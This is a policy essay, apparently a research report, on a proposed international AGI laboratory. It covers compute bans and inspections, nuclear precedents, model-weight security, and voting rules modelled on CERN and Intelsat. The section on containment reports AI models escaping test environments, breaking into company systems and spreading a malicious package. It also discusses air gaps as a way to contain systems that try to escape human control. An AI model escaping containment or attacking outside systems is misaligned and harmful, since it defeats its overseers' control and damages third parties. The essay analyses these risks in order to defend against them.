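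Like Conjecture's proposal, the draft sets two thresholds, but it gives numbers for them. New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would be unsupervised. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

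A limit on compute fails if methods keep improving, so the draft also bans research on much more efficient training for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce the ban because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. Officials would interview the researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

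This part of the plan has quickly become dated because it assumes that AI research needs scarce human experts, whom officials can find and question. A small group with a few good researchers and thousands of AI agents would have much less need to recruit and fewer people who might report it. Whistleblowers would still help, but interviews with former OpenAI staff would reveal less than they would have in 2025.

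Under the draft, a government would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus. With only the United States and China on it, the two countries most able to build a secret project could each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both run their own intelligence operations and requiring the technical body to give them everything it learns. If China blocked an inspection, American officials would probably suspect a violation, but they would still lack proof.

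They might then act without it. The draft allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group trying to build superintelligence, including states that never joined. These range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes on data centres, as a last resort and only on credible evidence. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate. A country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI chips before leaving.

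Scher and colleagues make this threat explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. The threat could also make a mistake very dangerous. The evidence that a data centre is training a forbidden model will often be ambiguous, and China is unlikely to treat an American strike on its territory as routine enforcement, whatever agreement it has signed. The threat is much more credible against a small country than against either of the two powers in charge.

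The authors concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, that it would mean giving up useful AI, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also accept that it would end the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and track researchers, although the authors think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny. They describe their numbers as guesses. In late 2025 they believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. Automated research has grown since then, which is the kind of progress they had in mind.

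The draft does not include a laboratory like MAGIC. A "globally-monitored AI development project" appears only among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, which the authors think might take decades. A supporter of MAGIC could add the laboratory as an exception from the start, but that would make the ban harder to maintain, because the laboratory would keep discovering more efficient methods. If one leaked, the limit everywhere else could be out of date the same day.

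Under both proposals, a worldwide ban would come in stages. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would pass national bans and later combine them in a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by advance notice of large training runs. Those early steps would be useful even if the rest never followed, since each side would learn how far it could trust the other's figures.

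### The Baruch Plan

Governments have discussed a monopoly of this kind before. In March 1946, a committee under the American official Dean Acheson published a report by advisers led by David Lilienthal. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. Countries could still use the safer products, such as medical isotopes. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on behalf of the United States.

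The advisers had considered and rejected letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection, because inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. If only the authority could run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its owners intended. The same reasoning favours MAGIC over national licences, because an inspector who found a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP outside the facility could call it a violation without knowing what the model was for.

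*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that the bomb had made such an impression that proposals which would normally have seemed naive received serious attention. The plan still failed. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme. Baruch had also added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began, and neither side would go first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

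A ban on AI research would raise the same problem of who goes first. If American companies had to close their projects only once MAGIC was running, China would have reason to suspect them of using the delay to extend their lead. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by applying the same limits to everyone from the same day, so that the leader gives up the most. This makes the offer fairer to China but harder to win support for in Washington. Their plan also requires consensus, which removes Baruch's most provocative demand but lets a great power block an inspection.

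The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that nuclear energy depends on materials that are unevenly distributed, and that bombs are expensive and hard to hide, whereas AI weapons may be cheap and easy to hide. This is too pessimistic about the most advanced models, at least for now. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories, which is a tighter bottleneck than uranium mining.

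But physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall tenfold in a year. A stolen model can also be copied a thousand times within a day, which a stolen bomb cannot. Inspections would be harder because a data centre can serve a hospital and train a forbidden model on the same day, while an enrichment plant has so few innocent uses that finding a secret one is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Most of the dangerous work is also now done by companies with shareholders and customers, rather than by governments as it was in 1946.

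After the Baruch Plan failed, states settled for weaker controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which has 191 parties, lets states keep their own nuclear plants subject to inspection, the arrangement Lilienthal's group had rejected. The treaty has probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea left. The world has so far survived those four exceptions. Scher and colleagues think it would not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence, so their proposal needs inspectors to control chips more reliably than they have controlled uranium.

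## Securing the site, the models and the staff

A worldwide ban would give MAGIC a monopoly only as long as nobody stole its work. Anyone who stole one of its models would have most of what the treaty forbade, without a training run for inspectors to find. The site would also have to prevent a dangerous system inside it from affecting the outside world. An air gap helps with both problems. Guards and vetting mostly help against theft, because they are meant to stop people from taking something out, whereas a dangerous AI would already be inside and have permission to use the computers.

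### Five levels of security

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. Its sensitive computers would have no link to outside networks. Patrols, cameras and biometric locks would protect the site. Scientists would go through strict background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives, and each know only part of the project. Anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and nobody could take a similar job after leaving. The site would be somewhere neutral, perhaps Singapore, which is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China.

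The rule about later jobs would add little in member states, because the ban would already make similar work illegal there. It would matter most in countries that had not joined, but the members' courts could not enforce it there.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a scale for judging measures like these. It draws on interviews with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights. It then describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

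| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, and only through restricted software |
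| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

MAGIC's air gap is an SL5 measure, but a site could have everything on Hausenloy and colleagues' list and still fall short of SL5, because RAND also calls for extremely reliable hardware and software suppliers and a security team that keeps searching for unknown flaws. An attacker needs only one way in, so strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

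AI companies are a long way from SL5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic had acknowledged in August that it could not yet stop state hackers who used advanced techniques (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). It said that no other leading developer could either.

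RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A task force that includes security staff from the leading companies has since drafted a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it began with the measures that take longest, such as new buildings and specially designed chips, because nobody can add these at short notice.

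*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) points out that secure data centres take years to build, while AI models improve in months. If governments agreed to create MAGIC tomorrow, it would probably have to open in buildings that the best intelligence agencies could get into, or wait until the end of the decade.

Even a finished SL5 site might not be secure against the most capable states. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed most about the highest security levels, where MAGIC would have to operate.

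### Keeping the weights in

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a site can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "enclaves" inside the isolated network, with a physical limit on the outgoing connection that would still work if other defences failed.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes) and the connection carries 10 kilobytes a second. Copying them would take

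2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than six years, even if the thief had the whole connection and nobody noticed. But 10 kilobytes is only about 1,700 words. If 30,000 AI agents shared the connection, roughly the number at work on Anthropic's internal platform, each could send out about three words a minute. A limit a hundred times higher would allow each agent about 330 words a minute, but it would also cut the time needed for the theft to 23 days.

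RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate research. From the numbers, a limit seems to be a strong defence when a few dozen scientists are using a model, but a much weaker one when the model is doing most of the laboratory's research.

The limit does not protect ideas. A more efficient training method may be only a few lines of code, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Leaking a method could be worse for MAGIC than losing a model, because it would also weaken the ban outside the project. The only real protection is to restrict who knows the method and to choose those people well.

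### What the Manhattan Project failed to keep secret

Hausenloy and colleagues are optimistic about security. They write that the US military kept the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The project did stay secret from the American public, and Germany and Japan learned little about it, but the Soviet Union had several sources inside it.

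The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British mission and worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who arrived at Los Alamos as a teenager, independently passed on information about the same design. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, supplied sketches of components. When President Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

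The Manhattan Project used the security measures that MAGIC would rely on, including guards, censorship of letters, a remote site and limits on what each group knew about the others' work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted those limits to be strict, but Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across groups because they could not solve the problems otherwise. That openness helped them build the bomb, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, spy for the Soviet Union.

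Fuchs also got in because Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its own scientists. British security had old reports that Fuchs was a communist. Any multinational laboratory would have the same weakness. MAGIC would depend on dozens of such assurances, some from governments that might want a spy inside. Its managers could insist on doing their own checks, but they couldn't learn much about an applicant's past without help from that person's home country.

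Even with stolen bomb designs, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium, whereas someone who stole a finished model would need only the computers to run it.

### Urenco and the subcontractor

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, still enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco is a closer precedent for MAGIC than CERN is in one respect, because the three countries had to share a technology while keeping it from everyone else.

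Urenco, the multinational uranium enrichment company, lost control of its centrifuge designs within a few years of its founding. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, where his work included translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge. In 1975 the Dutch authorities became suspicious and his employer moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which European companies made the parts. Pakistan used both to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

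Urenco's three governments were allies with capable security services, but Khan still got access through a legitimate job at a small firm that was less careful than the main plant. AI companies have had similar trouble. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. MAGIC would need many suppliers for its chips, cooling and software, and each member state would probably want some of the contracts.

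Urenco later began supplying centrifuges to a plant in the United States on a "black box" basis, so the Americans can enrich uranium but cannot study how the machines work. MAGIC could similarly let most researchers and member governments send questions to its models through restricted software, while only a small group handled the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought this group should number in the low tens.

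### Protecting the site from its own members

RAND expects that reaching SL5 will require help from national intelligence agencies, which know most about how other agencies attack. For an American company, that means the National Security Agency. At MAGIC, the most capable attackers would include the intelligence agencies of its leading members, so the United States and China would each be helping to secure the site against its own spies. Each could use that work to find weaknesses in the defences.

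This conflict might be manageable, because some of the strictest measures suit partners who distrust each other. Thiergart and colleagues would let nobody work alone in the most sensitive areas, and MAGIC could pair people from rival countries. They would also encrypt connections between sites twice, using equipment from two suppliers. If one supplier were American and the other Chinese, a secret weakness in just one of the devices would not expose the traffic.

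A neutral host makes sense because, as RAND warns, weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. But RAND also lists military takeover among the possible attacks, and Singapore could not hold the site against a great power determined to seize it.

A single-nation laboratory would have less of this trouble, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that American AI companies already employ many foreign engineers, some in posts that nobody else could fill, and that government clearances are too slow for the industry. So the companies could not eliminate the risk simply by hiring Americans. MAGIC would still have a harder problem, because its members would expect places for their own scientists, and the rules on which states may send researchers would limit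 its choice of staff.

### Containing the systems inside

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had left a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then examined more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. In one case the model uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 outside systems. Meta and Google also reported incidents.

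On 13 October, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries responded with an open letter. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes its three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyber-attacks should adopt strong containment at once, and should "initially default to air gapping" such models.
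- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise best practice in alignment and in forms of containment that allow more outside access than an air gap does.
- Developers should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

The signatories wanted the air gap as a short-term measure, until engineers developed safer ways to connect such models to the internet. On Hogarth's Island, the air gap would stay until someone could prove a system safe. The proposed body would also leave research with companies, although its standards and records of failures would be useful to an exclusive facility too. Canada's AI minister had already suggested a similar "technology stability board", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The EU's technology chief thought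 the existing AI Act was sufficient.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Report noted that he sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential risk. The signatories partly agree with him, since they also blamed lapses in standard security practice. I think the incidents support using air gaps, because the models got out of environments that their operators had not properly isolated. They also show how easily a competent organisation can wrongly believe that a system is isolated.

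Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) went further on AI that does AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, dated September and widely reported in October, they ask policymakers to consider requiring isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks, for some tests and uses of these systems. Isolation would protect weights and research results from theft and contain any system that tried to escape human control. Their co-authors include Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, who all signed in a personal capacity. Senior people at the companies Conjecture wanted to displace were therefore suggesting that governments consider one of the Island's main features, though inside private laboratories.

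An air gap would not contain a sufficiently capable system for ever. Thiergart thinks developers should treat advanced AI as a new kind of insider threat. She also thinks no design could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but that containment provides time to find something better. The draft SL5 standard has no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model, though many of its defences against spies would also hinder one. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will take years to develop, so MAGIC would have to write much of its own rulebook.

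### What isolation costs

Security on this scale slows research. When work is compartmentalised, scientists repeat one another's mistakes, and Thiergart told an audience in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret American programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. With no legal rivals, MAGIC could tolerate delay better than a company can, but not indefinitely if training methods kept improving elsewhere.

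An air gap also keeps useful things out. Researchers need software updates and new data, and either could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues would hold incoming data in a separate area until automatic checks and human reviewers had cleared it, but they admit that nobody can reliably detect the work of a sophisticated attacker. Models in everyday use search the web, send messages and operate other companies' software, which an air gap would prevent. MAGIC could build an imitation internet for its tests, but a model might recognise that it was fake.

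It is also unclear how customers could use a model that must stay off any network. RAND exempts models in public use from complete isolation and says more research is needed before such models can meet SL5. These difficulties support Hausenloy and colleagues' plan to begin with scientific discoveries. Staff could inspect the design of a new drug, for example, and carry it out of the building while the model stayed inside.

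The secrecy would be a break with CERN, whose founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Governments that distrust each other can work together at CERN partly because they have little to gain from spying on a laboratory that publishes its work. MAGIC's members would have to take a good deal on trust. Its scientists would give up the publications on which academic careers depend, and those who left could not legally continue in their field in any member state. Some of the best would refuse to join, and unhappy former employees with valuable knowledge and no prospect of using it would be obvious targets for foreign agencies.

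### One site or a network

MAGIC's alternative of fewer than ten linked laboratories would bring in more scientific approaches and help with recruitment. Thiergart doubts that companies could get their best engineers to move to a data centre in the desert, and it would be harder to persuade them to move to a laboratory on another continent.

The number of sites that hold the model weights matters more for security than the number of offices. If ten laboratories held the same model, a thief would only need to copy it from the least secure one. Each laboratory would also need its own guards, suppliers and vetted technicians, who are scarce at the SL5 level.

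A network of sites would protect better against sabotage and seizure than a single site. A fire or a missile could end the work of a single site, and any government that captured it would have the world's only legal frontier laboratory. If several countries held copies of the models, none could gain a monopoly by seizing the copy on its territory, although any of them could still leave the project and keep a working model. Because MAGIC exists to stop dangerous models from spreading, the theft of a copy would be much more serious than a fire that destroyed a year's research.

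Thiergart and colleagues' design suggests a compromise in which the isolated network can include distant offices, all built to the same physical standard, but each enclave has to fit inside one facility. Staff would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train a single model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with two layers of encryption.

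MAGIC could keep its weights and large training runs at one site, with an encrypted backup elsewhere, and let most of its scientists work from a few secure offices in other countries. If the long-distance connections proved too risky, those scientists would have to move to the site or work on smaller models whose loss would do little harm.

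## Who would govern the facility and share its benefits

Conjecture asked for "multinational backing and supervision", and Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a treaty open to every country, but neither proposal includes a voting rule. The member states would have to decide:

- whether to start a larger training run, which might produce a system nobody can control
- whether to stop a run, perhaps within hours and on incomplete evidence
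- whether to release a system, which is hard to undo once people depend on it
- which states to admit, and whether to expel one
- how to divide the scientific results and the income

A rule that suits one of these decisions can be dangerous for another. Requiring every member's consent before a release may be sensible, but if stopping a run also required unanimity, one state could keep a dangerous run going.

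### One state, one vote at CERN

CERN began as an attempt to catch up with the United States. *Cool heads in the cold war* (Petitjean, 2006) recounts that European physicists started planning a joint laboratory in 1949, after the war had shut most of their countries out of nuclear research. The American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the idea in June 1950 at a conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The Soviet Union had by then tested a nuclear bomb, so the United States had less reason for secrecy and was willing to help. Britain thought it was ahead of its neighbours and preferred a modest annex to Niels Bohr's laboratory in Copenhagen. One British physicist called the larger plan one of UNESCO's "high-flown and crazy ideas", but Britain eventually joined. Twelve states signed the convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year.

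CERN took five years to go from decision to implementation, which Petitjean considers unusually short for an intergovernmental organisation. Its founders had an easier task than MAGIC's would, because they excluded Eastern Europe, apart from Yugoslavia, and so did not have to bring Cold War rivals into one laboratory.

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member sends up to two delegates to a Council and has one vote. The Council decides most questions by simple majority, but it needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a budget, begin a major new programme or appoint a director-general, and a unanimous vote to admit a state. Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* puts the total for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4 per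 cent and Estonia 0.17 per cent.

Chatham House argues that equal votes prevent any one member from abusing its position. Equal votes also allow small contributors to outvote large ones. The 13 of CERN's 25 members that pay least form a majority, but together they contribute only 12.5 per cent of the money. CERN has therefore added a financial test for some decisions. Under the rules CERN (2022) approved for its Finance Committee, a budget recommendation needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting, and those in favour must pay at least 70 per cent of the contributions of all the states present. Germany and Britain together pay 35.5 per cent, so they can block a budget recommendation if both oppose it.

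CERN's treatment of Russia shows how such a council handles a breakdown in relations. Russia was a non-voting observer. The Council suspended that status two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but let the cooperation agreement run until it expired in November 2024. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war. About 90 of them found posts in Europe or the United States that allowed them to stay. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year in Russian payments and equipment worth 50 million francs.

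CERN could safely take nearly three years because it would have published most of what departing physicists took home anyway. Scientists leaving MAGIC, however, would know how to build the systems that the treaty banned. CERN's convention lets two-thirds of the members expel a state that breaks its obligations, but if MAGIC expelled the United States or China, the worldwide ban would probably collapse too.

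The Council is also slow when there is no crisis. According to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), it asked CERN's management in May 2026 to prepare a decision on the next accelerator, and it hopes to be ready to make that decision by 2028. Physicists can wait that long, but a council might have less than two days to decide whether to stop a training run.

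### Intelsat and American control

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites, gave the most votes to the members that used it most. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. The founders estimated each member's use from its long-distance telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members would dilute that share, but under the agreements it could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

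The allies still had some power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

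Intelsat's members put in capital and paid for the service. In exchange, they got satellite links, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the United States gave up management of the system and accepted a 40 per cent cap on its votes.

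Forethought concludes that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. It accepted less influence later in exchange for speed and control at the start. The allies accepted American dominance partly because they expected, correctly, to bargain from a stronger position later.

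I doubt that the same exchange would work as well for AGI. Europe's technology had improved by the 1970s, but a country that signed an interim agreement on AGI could find at the renegotiation that the project no longer needed its chips or scientists, because the most important decisions had already been made and the project had built a system that could replace them. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if it expects its dominance to grow.

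Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders would share 15 per cent, and all countries that kept to the rules would share another 10 per cent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would not get votes.

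Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which include releasing a model, choosing which company develops the AI and setting limits on the AI's values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Starting a larger training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could decide when to build the next model, provided development followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

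### The European blueprint

CFG would give its European laboratory a board of political representatives, one from each member state. Voting power would depend partly on investment, major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and a representative of the European Commission could break ties. CFG prefers politicians to scientists on the board because AI is already political, and it fears that a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. The executive director would run the laboratory day to day.

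Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish parts of its findings. The other would advise on building and releasing larger systems, but the politicians could overrule it. CFG also wants a plan that specifies in advance which new checks will apply once the systems reach certain capabilities. This is a good idea for any such laboratory because members will find it easier to agree on a limit before they know whose project it will stop.

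### One release, five members

Suppose five states own a laboratory. A has 55 per cent of the shares, B has 20, C and D have 10 each, and E has 5. A and E want to release a new system, but B, C and D want more testing.

| Rule | Who can force the release through | Who can block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Any three members | Any three members | Fails, 2 to 3 |
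| Votes by share, simple majority | A alone | A alone | Passes with 60 per cent |
| Votes by share, two-thirds majority | A with B, or A with any two of C, D and E | A alone, or B with any two of C, D and E | Fails with 60 per cent |
| One vote each, simple majority, veto for A and B | A and B with any other member | A alone, B alone, or C, D and E together | Fails |

If each state had one vote, C, D and E could release the system against the wishes of the two states that own three-quarters of it. A great power would be unlikely to accept that. If a simple majority of shares were enough, A could release the system without consulting anyone. The two-thirds rule is close to Forethought's plan for major decisions, in which the United States' agreement would be necessary but not sufficient to release a model.

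Large states would probably insist on being able to block decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a similar vote, over rules that states would build into AI chips. It warns that other members could otherwise vote together against a large state, for instance to slow the kind of chip it uses or to make it share its technology. Scher and colleagues go furthest with their consensus rule for the United States and China, and they keep the council small so that it can respond quickly.

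The table assumes that nothing happens when a vote fails, but if a training run is already under way, a failed vote to stop it means the run continues. Under the two-thirds rule, A alone could defeat a motion to stop. The same rule would be much safer if every run halted automatically at set points and the members had to vote to continue, because A would then need the support of B or two of the smaller members to keep the run going. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends checkpoints of this kind for an American government project, with developers having to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Both technical staff and leaders could also call an emergency pause.

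The disadvantage is that a minority could hold up harmless work. For example, B might refuse to let a run continue until A made a concession on something unrelated, such as how to divide income.

### A wide ban and a narrow laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that including more countries makes secrets harder to keep. They propose that as many states as possible join the ban, but that only a small group work on the most advanced research. Candidates for this group would be selected based on expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with a mixture of nationalities where possible. The United States and China could start the project with a few supporters, but they would have to promise early and credibly that everyone else could join.

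CFG also proposes two levels of membership. Full members would have votes and access to sensitive models, while partial members would have access to work that is less secret and could continue their own AI research. MAGIC's outer members, however, would give up the right to build advanced AI and might never see what was happening inside the laboratory, so they would need much better guarantees.

Many of these states have had little say so far. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance, and only seven countries took part in all of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Many non-nuclear states complain that the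 nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

Excluded states may also be able to join another body. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, emphasising sovereignty and development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this with clubs that admit only states that already share certain values, and suggests that many states will prefer a body whose only membership condition is sovereignty.

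Hausenloy and colleagues reply that poorer countries have even less influence now, when a few companies make the decisions in private, even though these countries may suffer some of the worst damage. This is true, but a country can think the present arrangement unfair and still refuse to make it permanent by treaty. A better reply is that MAGIC could keep its research secret without keeping its policy secret. After 1973 Intelsat had an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside bodies that weighted votes by use or investment. MAGIC's outer members could similarly vote on releases and on the division of income without seeing the model weights. They would need independent experts to explain what they were voting on.

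### Dividing the benefits

Sharing MAGIC's early scientific discoveries with one more country would cost almost nothing, so every member could receive them. If MAGIC's general-purpose systems later earned money, the members would have to share the income "equitably", but Hausenloy and colleagues do not define the word.

Forethought's draft would reserve 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. Suppose the project paid out $1 trillion in profits in a year and 190 countries qualified. India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would get about 0.03 per cent of the profits from the equal half and 0.89 per cent from the population half, or about $9 billion in total. That is $6 per person. The American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, though the United States would have invested in proportion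 to its equity, while India would get this share without investing. But if AGI also replaced much of the work that Indians do for foreign companies, $6 each would be poor compensation.

Whether that is fair depends on what the payment is for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes one argument for sharing, that everyone should get some of the benefit because everyone bears some of the risk. It also notes that many international agreements are closer to a deal, in which countries receive something in return for what they provide. Under MAGIC, the poorer states would provide compliance with the ban. A small country with no large data centres has little to offer by complying, so a deal would give it much less than the argument from shared risk would.

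Access to the models may matter more than income. Sastry and colleagues suggest that customers in member countries could use a joint project's model over the internet, or that the project could license national bodies to adapt it and offer it at home. Either method keeps the weights secure, but also lets the project cut a country off. Forethought proposes doing this deliberately, by shutting countries that broke the rules out of all AI-related trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar plan to restrict trade with states that lack a safety certificate. This would be a strong incentive to obey, but a country that depended on the model might not feel that its consent was very free.

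The TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which Hausenloy and colleagues cite as an example of poorer countries gaining access to medicines, is an odd choice because it also required most of those countries to grant patents on medicines. They had to campaign for years to make its exceptions usable. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which the paper also cites, is more encouraging. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them pay for it. This suggests that MAGIC's treaty should include payments to poorer countries from the start, instead of a promise to share profits that may never come.

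### If the host seizes the site

According to CERN (2017), its legal agreements with its hosts, Switzerland and France, make its premises inviolable and give the organisation and its staff immunity from the courts. These agreements have worked well, but neither host has had much reason to break them. A government that seized CERN would get a very large machine it could not move and results it could already read, whereas one that seized MAGIC might get the most powerful technology in the world.

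Forethought therefore relies on technical measures as well as law. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. If there were nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States could not decrypt the weights alone, but any four founders could prevent the other five from doing so.

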